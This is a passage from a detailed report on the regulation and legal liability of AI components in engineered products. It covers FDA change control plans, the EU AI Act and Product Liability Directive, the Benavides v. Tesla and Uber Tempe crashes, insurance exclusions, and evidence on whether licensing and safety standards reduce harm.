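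*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found such plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Other counts disagree. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* lists 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024, including 15 for radiology devices. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. Inconsistent FDA records may explain part of the difference, since the agency's public database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for 9 of the 34. All these figures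 count authorised plans, so they don't show how many manufacturers have updated a device under one.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One possible reason is that a manufacturer has to specify its tests before it knows what the next model will look like. Another is that small changes don't need a submission anyway, while large ones may not fit the plan.

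The radiology review also scored how fully the public summaries described each plan. The average was 5 out of 8, and some scored zero. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring or how much the input data would have to change before the manufacturer retrained the model. The FDA asks for retraining triggers in its guidance, so the confidential files may contain some, but a hospital engineer choosing a device cannot see those files.

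Such triggers are technically feasible. Afdideh and colleagues compared batches of patient records from two hospitals with a reference set from the first. With batches of at least 500 patients, their method detected every batch from the second hospital and raised no false alarms about the first. However, it cannot detect a change in how symptoms relate to the disease, and such a change could make a model wrong even when its inputs look normal.

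### Substantial modification in the EU

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system that undergoes a *substantial modification* needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act has no separate procedure for approving a change plan.

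For systems that keep learning in use, the Act also states explicitly that changes planned and documented in advance don't count. A company that retrains its model in-house and then releases fixed weights would have to rely on the general definition, which should give the same result.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it is unclear how much detail the advance description needs. A provider might write "annual retraining on new data", or specify the data, tests and pass marks, as the FDA expects. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A vague description would leave more room for later changes, so providers have a reason to write one unless assessors refuse it. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines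 on the subject.

CERRE also describes a hospital that uses AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm after surgery. The first vendor retrains its model as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. This retraining is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose the alarm system watches patients more closely if their estimated risk is above 5%, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 6% to 4%. The alarm may now come later, although nobody has changed the alarm system. Its vendor tested it with the old estimates and may not know about the update.

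### When the supplier changes the model

Engineers are used to parts going out of production. If a manufacturer discontinues a relay, a plant can buy enough spares to last for years. It can't stockpile a model that it uses over the internet, because the weights stay on the supplier's computers.

Suppose an engineering firm uses a supplier's model to find cracks in photographs of bridges, after testing it on 2,000 photographs of known cracks. If the supplier replaces the model, the firm's test results describe a model it can no longer use. The firm may not know about the change. If a missed crack later leads to an accident, investigators cannot rerun the old model to find out why it missed the crack. Saved inputs and outputs would show the old model's results, but not what it would have produced for a slightly different photograph.

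New versions of a model can be much worse at particular tasks. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about as good as guessing.

Many suppliers offer dated model versions that are meant to stay the same, and an engineer should use one where possible. This protects against unannounced changes, but when the supplier retires the version, the engineer has to validate a replacement by the supplier's deadline or stop using the model.

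The firm can also rerun its test photographs regularly. If the miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a set of 2,000 photographs would show about 80 misses instead of 40, which is hard to overlook. A set of 200 would show about eight instead of four, which is weak evidence that the model has become worse in general. If the old model answered consistently, changed answers to the same photographs can reveal a new model even when the miss rate stays the same.

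The manufacturer of a regulated product needs to control when the model changes. A medical device company can hardly follow its FDA plan if a supplier replaces the model before the company has tested the new one. According to CERRE, whether such a replacement is a substantial modification in the EU depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A manufacturer can ask for a contract that provides advance notice and a long overlap between versions, but a small one may have little bargaining power. For a safety function, a model whose weights the manufacturer holds is usually the better choice, even if a newer one is available online.

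## Who is liable when AI contributes to a failure?

If a supplier replaces its crack-detection model and the new one misses a crack in a bridge, the firm that inspected the bridge will probably face the first claim, for negligence. The maker of a car with a faulty pedestrian detector can face strict liability instead.

### The engineer who relied on AI

Suppose an engineer in North Carolina uses a language model to help design a retaining wall. The design has no drainage, but the engineer doesn't notice and seals the drawings. After heavy rain the wall collapses and injures a neighbour. To win a negligence claim, the neighbour has to show that a reasonably competent engineer would have caught the omission. It makes little difference that the mistake came from an AI tool, because a competent engineer checks a retaining wall's drainage before sealing the drawings.

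The case is harder if an ordinary check would miss the mistake, such as a plausible value for soil strength that the model invented. The court would then have to decide how carefully a competent engineer checks AI output, and the profession has no settled practice yet. English courts normally accept what the engineer did if a responsible body of engineers would have done the same, unless that practice has no logical basis. American courts often leave a conflict between experts to the jury. A court could also find, as in the 1932 tugboat case, that most of the profession was skipping an easy and obvious check.

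Lawyers on both sides will look for written rules, which carry different weight:

- **Safety laws and building codes:** Many US states treat an unexcused breach as negligence in itself, if the rule exists to prevent that kind of accident. Compliance helps the engineer, but courts usually treat the law as a minimum.
- **Licensing boards' rules and binding professional standards:** Courts generally accept these as evidence of what a competent professional does, although their main purpose is discipline.
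- **Voluntary standards, guidance and ethics opinions:** Experts can cite them, and the other side can argue that they were too strict, too lax or out of date.

Guidance on AI can therefore affect a court case before any board disciplines an engineer for ignoring it. For example, North Carolina's guidelines call for records of data inputs and validation. An engineer without such records would struggle to show that anyone had checked the soil value.

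A neighbour harmed by the failure must still prove negligence, but an engineer who has sealed the drawings cannot pass the blame to the tool. If the AI left out the drainage, that explains how the mistake began, but it was the engineer's job to catch it. When Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

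Engineers trusted computers too much long before language models. In January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow, hours after thousands of people left a basketball game. The designers had relied on a computer analysis that assumed better bracing than the roof had. During construction, the roof sagged about twice as much as the analysis predicted, and the engineers dismissed the difference. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the engineers' reliance on the program, but that reliance would have been a poor excuse for ignoring the measurements.

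### What software contracts disclaim

An engineer who has paid the neighbour might try to recover the money from the software vendor, but most software contracts make this difficult. Vendors typically supply the product "as is", require the customer to check the output, and limit their liability to roughly what the customer has paid. Design software vendors often add that their product is no substitute for professional judgement.

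American courts have enforced licence terms that limit a software vendor's liability to construction companies. The contractor M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug, but its licence limited damages to the price of the software, and Washington's Supreme Court upheld that limit in 2000. An engineer who pays a small monthly subscription for an AI tool under similar terms could recover little from the vendor after a multimillion-dollar failure.

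These terms bind the customer but not normally an injured neighbour who never agreed to them. The neighbour could in principle sue the vendor, but suing the engineer is usually much simpler. To win against the vendor, the neighbour would have to show that the tool was defective or the vendor careless, and that the engineer's failure to check didn't break the causal link between the tool and the collapse.

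### How insurers are changing their policies

Professional indemnity insurance, called professional liability insurance in the United States, covers professionals against claims of negligence. Traditional policies rarely mention AI, so they generally cover a negligent design whatever tool the engineer used. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, which removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. The insurer might invoke it even if the engineer only used a language model to tidy up the report containing the mistake.

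That November, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage from a business's operations and products. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. Another excludes only defamation and similar harms, and the third applies to products and completed work. The exclusions define generative AI in terms of models that create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A pedestrian detector probably falls outside this definition, although an insurer could argue that a detection is a "response".

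The general liability exclusions matter less to consulting engineers, whose general policies usually exclude professional services anyway. An AI exclusion in professional indemnity insurance is much more serious, because the engineer would still owe the neighbour compensation but might have to pay it personally. Each insurer decides whether to add these exclusions, so the new wording doesn't show how many engineers have lost cover. A few insurers also sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla launched one in 2025, backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

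### The EU's new product liability law

From 9 December 2026, makers of software and AI systems will face strict liability across the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, No. 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive clearly treats software as a product, whether a customer buys it inside a car, downloads it or uses it over the internet, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

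Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. But if a carmaker builds a volunteer's free pedestrian detector into a car, the carmaker is liable for the detector's defects.

Design engineers could also face strict liability for digital files that control machines, such as 3D printers, because these files count as products. If an engineering firm sells a defective design file for a printed bracket, it can be strictly liable when the bracket breaks and injures someone. An engineer who supplied the same design on paper would normally be liable only for negligence. However, information by itself is not a product, so courts may have to decide whether an AI tool's written advice counts as information or as the output of a defective program.

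Only people, not companies, can claim. They can recover for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. A warehouse worker hit by a forklift could claim for the injury, but the warehouse company could not claim under this law for damaged stock.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any ability to learn after sale. For a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm (the example in the law) or an automatic braking system, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

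### Evidence and presumptions

Someone injured by a machine learning component usually can't see its test results. Under the new law, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and the company may have to compile new documents from its data.

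In a case about a pedestrian detector, a lawyer would probably ask for the safety case, the error log and the results for different types of pedestrian. The companies that worked on SMIRK were reluctant to put their names on such records, and the new law gives other companies a similar reason to be cautious. But a company that keeps no records would find it harder to defend itself.

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect, and that the defect caused the damage. The court presumes a defect in three situations:

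- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, including a rule requiring it to keep logs;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that one caused the other.

The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive technical difficulty in proving them. The law mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

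### Defects that arrive with an update

Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their control. Under the new law, they cannot use this defence for software, updates or missing safety updates that are within their control. They have that control as long as they can supply updates. If a carmaker sells a safe pedestrian detector in 2027 and an update in 2028 makes it miss twice as many people at night, the carmaker is liable for the resulting injuries if the new version is defective.

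The law doesn't require manufacturers to provide updates, but they can be liable if a product becomes unsafe without them. If they supply an update and the owner fails to install it, they are not liable for harm caused by its absence. An injured bystander could then have no claim against the manufacturer for that harm, although the manufacturer would still be liable for a defect present when it sold the car. Releasing a better detector later doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

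The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on sale. The ten years restart if the product is substantially modified, including by an update or by an AI system's continued learning, but not after an ordinary update.

### When the new law applies

The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the original text said after 9 December and was later corrected. Cars sold earlier remain under the old law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that any substantial modification "or update" after the date may bring an older product under the new rules. The warning about updates seems too broad, because only a substantial modification makes an existing product count as new.

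The EU's 27 countries also have to write the Directive into national law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer 2026. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps but published no draft, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), and Germany published it on 27 October. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry draft.

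An injured person normally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive until national law implements it. If a country misses the deadline, someone hurt by a new product may have to rely on the old law, although courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ slightly. The Directive lets manufacturers avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available at the time, but countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. Finland already excludes it and will continue to, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden also proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, which might help claimants benefit from the presumption.

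### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people harmed by a careless user of AI, such as a hospital that ignored a system's instructions, to obtain evidence and show that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*).

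Claims against careless users therefore remain under national law, where courts are dividing responsibility between designers and users case by case, according to LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?*. The withdrawal matters more to an engineer's clients than to people hit by a defective car. If an engineer negligently relies on an AI tool, the client must still prove fault without the help the proposal would have provided.

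### Benavides v. Tesla

A US court has already divided blame between a driver and the maker of an automated driving feature. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

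The driver, McGee, had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and let them use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest.

Compensatory damages totaled about $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, so Tesla owed about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed.

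*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, describes how the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla's appeal in July 2026. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The effect of that limit could depend on which compensatory figure it applies to. Three times Tesla's share would be about $129 million, which would save the company about $71 million, but three times the full compensatory damages of $129 million would be $387 million, well above the punitive award. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

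The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and Autopilot requires human supervision. But the verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a crash even when the driver clearly wasn't paying attention.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

An earlier crash in Tempe, Arizona, had a very different result for the people involved. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over if the automated system made a mistake. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up too late.

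According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movement. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and cut the safety staff in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

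Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

The Arizona case differs from *Benavides* partly because it was a criminal case and *Benavides* was a civil one. The Florida jury in *Benavides* also put most of the blame on the driver, and Uber also paid compensation. But in Arizona only the safety driver faced punishment by a court, although engineers and managers had made the decisions that left the car dependent on one person's attention.

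### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has decided that the driver should not be responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it expects the car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself.

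The person in the driving seat is a *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, they generally cannot be guilty of an offence such as dangerous driving, but they must respond if the car signals them to take over. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. Regulators can fine the authorised company or suspend its authorisation. It is a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or to give them false safety information.

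Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person, who doesn't have to understand the software or sue a car company. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

The government has been aiming to start the full system in the second half of 2027. The system would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot required him to keep watching the road. Vasquez would probably have remained responsible too, since she was supervising a test.

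### A missed wheelchair user

The differences between these systems are clearest when they apply to the same accident. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h in daylight, and a man in a wheelchair crosses the road 40 metres ahead. The pedestrian detector misses him, and the car hits him. If the detector had detected him at once, the car would have stopped in about 20 metres, including a half-second delay.

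The carmaker had followed ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. Its detector missed 600 of 40,000 pedestrians in the test images, or 1.5%, which met the company's own limit of 2%. But only 60 of those pedestrians were in wheelchairs, and the detector missed 18 of them, or 30%. Leaving out all 60 would have changed the overall miss rate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

| Where and how | Who pays | What the injured man must prove | Does following ISO/PAS 8800 protect the payer? |
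|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, driver assistance | Carmaker and driver, each for their share | Defective design or warnings, or carelessness; that it caused the injury | It is useful evidence but not a complete defence |
| EU, new product liability law | Carmaker, and the detector's supplier if the detector is defective | Defect, injury and causal link, with possible presumptions | No, though the court may consider it |
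| Britain, driver assistance | Normally the driver's insurer | That the driver was careless | It has little bearing on the claim against the driver |
| Britain, authorised self-driving | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | No, but it may help the carmaker if the insurer sues |

In Florida, the man's lawyers could argue that training the same detector with more images of wheelchair users was a reasonable alternative design. They might need the company's training data and an expert to retrain the model and show that this would have worked. Florida courts sometimes allow a jury to infer a defect from the way a product failed. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that an appeals court kept this rule in August when it upheld a $103 million award against Ford over an exploding Mustang. A missed pedestrian is less obviously a malfunction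 than an explosion, since every detector misses some people.

If the damages were $10 million and the jury blamed the driver for 60% of the accident, the carmaker would owe $4 million. The man would have to recover the remaining $6 million from the driver, whose insurance might cover only a small part of it.

In the EU, the carmaker would owe the injured wheelchair user full compensation, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The carmaker could then try to recover some of it from the driver. The car's motor insurer would often pay first and then take over the injured man's claim against the carmaker. Either he or the insurer could ask for the detector's test results. One missed wheelchair user would be weak evidence of a defect, but a 30% miss rate would be much stronger, particularly for a system designed to prevent such accidents.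 If a court found this version of the detector defective, it might also treat other cars running it as defective, because the law allows this for products from the same series.

The carmaker could not rely on the defence that complying with the law had caused the defect, because ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to leave wheelchairs out of their data. It also could not plausibly argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, because its own tests had revealed it. The man's lawyers might even dispute that the carmaker had followed ISO/PAS 8800, since developers following it are supposed to look for dangerous gaps in their data.

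In Britain, if the car was driving itself under an authorisation, the insurer would have to pay even if the detector met every standard. If the car was using only ordinary driver assistance, the man would claim against the driver, who should have seen him from 40 metres away. He or the insurer could also pursue the carmaker under Britain's older product liability law, which lacks the EU's new presumptions.

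If the carmaker had hired a licensed consulting engineer to approve the test plan, the man might sue the engineer as well. He would have to show that the engineer owed him a duty of care and that a competent engineer would have asked for more than 60 images. The engineer could cite ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence of good practice, but that document sets no minimum number of images of wheelchair users, so the court would depend on expert testimony.

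Following the specification could affect the size of an American award more than whether the carmaker is liable. In Florida, punitive damages generally require intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and they made up $200 million of the $243 million awarded in *Benavides*. A carmaker that had honestly tried to find gaps in its data would have a good argument against punitive damages. But if managers had seen the 30% figure and sold the car anyway, the records the carmaker kept under ISO/PAS 8800 could become the main evidence against it.

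## Do licensing and safety standards reduce harm?

When a court treats compliance with a standard as evidence of care, it assumes that following the standard makes people safer. Researchers have rarely tested that assumption directly. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons made for other reasons, and much of it concerns electricians, medical devices and robotaxis rather than engineers.

### Licensing and injuries

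Electricians are a useful group to study because their work is dangerous and American states regulate it differently. The number of states (counting the District of Columbia) that licensed electricians at state level rose from 38 in 1992 to 45 in 2007. Over the same period, electricians' injury rate fell from 6.5 to 2.4 per 100 workers a year. But new federal rules in the mid-1990s also reduced work on live circuits, and the injury rate fell most in 1996.

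To separate licensing from such national changes, economists compared each state with itself over time. Their model was roughly

$$y_{st} = \beta R_{st} + \gamma X_{st} + \delta_s + \eta_t + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Here $y_{st}$ is the injury rate in state $s$ and year $t$, $R_{st}$ measures how strict the licensing rules were, $X_{st}$ covers factors such as workers' ages and union membership, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is random error. $\delta_s$ accounts for permanent differences between states, and $\eta_t$ accounts for anything that changed nationwide in a given year. $\beta$ therefore measures how injury rates changed when a state tightened its rules and others didn't.

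The economists found no systematic effect on injuries, time off work or deaths. Stricter rules were associated with more reported injuries, perhaps because licensing brings paperwork that records minor injuries.

This is weaker evidence against licensing than it sounds, because the estimate is imprecise. The estimated effect of state licensing was 0.85 fewer deaths a year per 10,000 electricians, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6 fewer to 0.9 more. The average death rate was about 2 per 10,000, so the interval is consistent with licensing preventing every death or increasing deaths by almost half. Only seven states introduced state licensing during the study, two of them in its final year.

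The economists also counted only injuries to electricians, but bad wiring may hurt a house's occupants years later, and an engineer's licence is mainly meant to protect people like them. Research by the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, an advocacy group critical of licensing, has the same limitation. It found that stricter rules had no effect on injuries among security guards and emergency medical technicians.

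There is less evidence on engineers. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018), in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, found that licensing had a small and often insignificant effect on engineers' pay and hours, and suggested that the regulation was too diffuse to matter much. That is plausible because the industrial exemption covers many engineers, but pay and hours don't measure how often designs fail. The Merrimack Valley explosions showed how an unsealed design can go wrong, but a single accident is not enough to estimate how much safer sealed designs are.

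### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA clears most AI-enabled medical devices without requiring the manufacturer to test them on patients first. Some manufacturers do clinical tests anyway, so researchers can compare clinically tested devices with untested ones.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the recalls, and 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. The count excludes software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, which could include updates made under an FDA change plan.

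Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too early. Alternatively, these companies may sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. A rarely used device may never be recalled, however bad it is. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

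*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference between the first two rows mostly disappears after adjustment. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues' model gives a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study (95% interval 1.2–12.7%) and a 4.9% chance without one (1.6–16.8%). The two intervals overlap almost completely.

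The type of device seemed to matter more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. A manufacturer may recall a scanner because of an electrical fault, even if its AI works correctly. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for device type.

However, Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale. If clinical studies prevent recalls by exposing such problems early, this adjustment would hide part of the studies' benefit.

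Whether a manufacturer reported a clinical study is also a crude measure of how well it tested the device. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found details of the study design for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with reported clinical studies.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has published the most detailed safety figures for a product that depends on learned components. In the latest peer-reviewed study, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They combined state crash records with detailed traffic data to match the human benchmark to the places, days and hours in which Waymo's cars drove. Waymo (2026) reported that over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected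 from the benchmark, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Human drivers do only about 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., when crash rates are several times higher than average, according to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*. The share of Waymo's driving done in those hours is about four times as large. If the overnight crash rate were four times the rate at other hours, human drivers on Waymo's schedule would crash about 13% more often than they do on their own schedule, so a benchmark that ignored the time of day would be unfair to Waymo.

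Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a more independent comparison in *Rise of the machines*, for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers in the United States report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

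By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The comparison still relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, taken from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. No national rule requires robotaxi companies to publish their mileage, and the other companies release little or none.

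Teoh and colleagues found an even bigger difference for injury crashes, 81%, partly because nobody was inside nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars affect such comparisons. Someone was injured in 28% of the crashes Jang studied that involved driverless cars and 66% of those that involved human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap.

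The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to extract facts from them, including which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them. Teoh and colleagues relied on similar descriptions to find that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. But Jang also found, using the recorded contact points instead, that automated cars were much less likely to be the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes.

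Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison. In data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had none in about 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of doing the same. Serious injuries are more informative. According to EVwire, Waymo had covered more than 220 million driverless miles by March 2026 and reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than its human benchmark. That works out to about 3 crashes, compared with about 48 at the benchmark rate.

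This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. But it doesn't show whether safety standards contributed, because there is no otherwise identical fleet that ignored them to compare against. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also operated in San Francisco under the same federal reporting order. It stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, so the rules the two companies shared didn't guarantee the same result.

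### How practitioners apply the standards

Khan Mohammad Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023). The interviewees struggled to write requirements in advance, break them down and trace them. They also had trouble specifying what the training data and its labels should contain, and often relied on driving scenarios and the operational design domain instead. Markus Borg and colleagues held workshops with Swedish automotive experts for *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018). The experts confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of neural networks.

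Both studies came out before ISO/PAS 8800, so they can't show whether engineers now find the work easier. Interviewees may also describe the process their company is supposed to follow rather than the one it actually follows. One team might spend months looking for pedestrians its detector misses, while another fills in the required documents the week before an assessment. Both teams could say they follow the standard, and a study that relied only on reported compliance would treat them as the same.

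### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of a standard

Companies that choose to follow a standard may already have been safer. Suppose 100 careful companies each cause one injury a year, and 100 careless companies each cause three. If 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones adopt a standard, the adopters will average 1.4 injuries a year and the others 2.6. The standard will seem to prevent 46% of injuries even if it has no effect. Researchers can adjust for a company's size and products, but it is much harder to measure how careful its managers are.

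When a standard is compulsory, researchers have no exempt companies to use as a comparison. They can compare injuries before and after the rule, but other things will have changed too. For learned components, the models themselves may improve a great deal in the time it takes to introduce a standard.

Near misses are more common than injuries and could provide more data, but companies often don't publish them. Even among the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read, nearly all were at least partly blacked out, and some completely. In June 2025 the US regulator raised the threshold for reporting robotaxi crashes. The change makes the reports easier to compare with police records, but researchers will see fewer of the minor collisions that might reveal a fault before it hurts someone.

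A good standard can increase recalls, because companies that must monitor their products will find more faults. A researcher who counts only recalls could conclude that the standard had made the products more dangerous.

### A study that could isolate the effect

A randomised trial would deal with most of these problems. Researchers could recruit development teams to build the same pedestrian detector and randomly assign some of them to follow ISO/PAS 8800. An independent assessor would check that those teams followed it. The other teams would work as they normally do. Both groups would have the same budget and number of hours, because otherwise the trial might only show that spending more time on a detector improves it.

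Testers who didn't know which teams had followed the standard would then run every detector through the same simulated encounters, including some that the instructions never mentioned, such as a person in a wheelchair or a road worker bending down. The main result would be how often the car failed to brake in time. These failures happen often enough in simulation to measure without waiting for real injuries.

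The number of teams depends on how much their results vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

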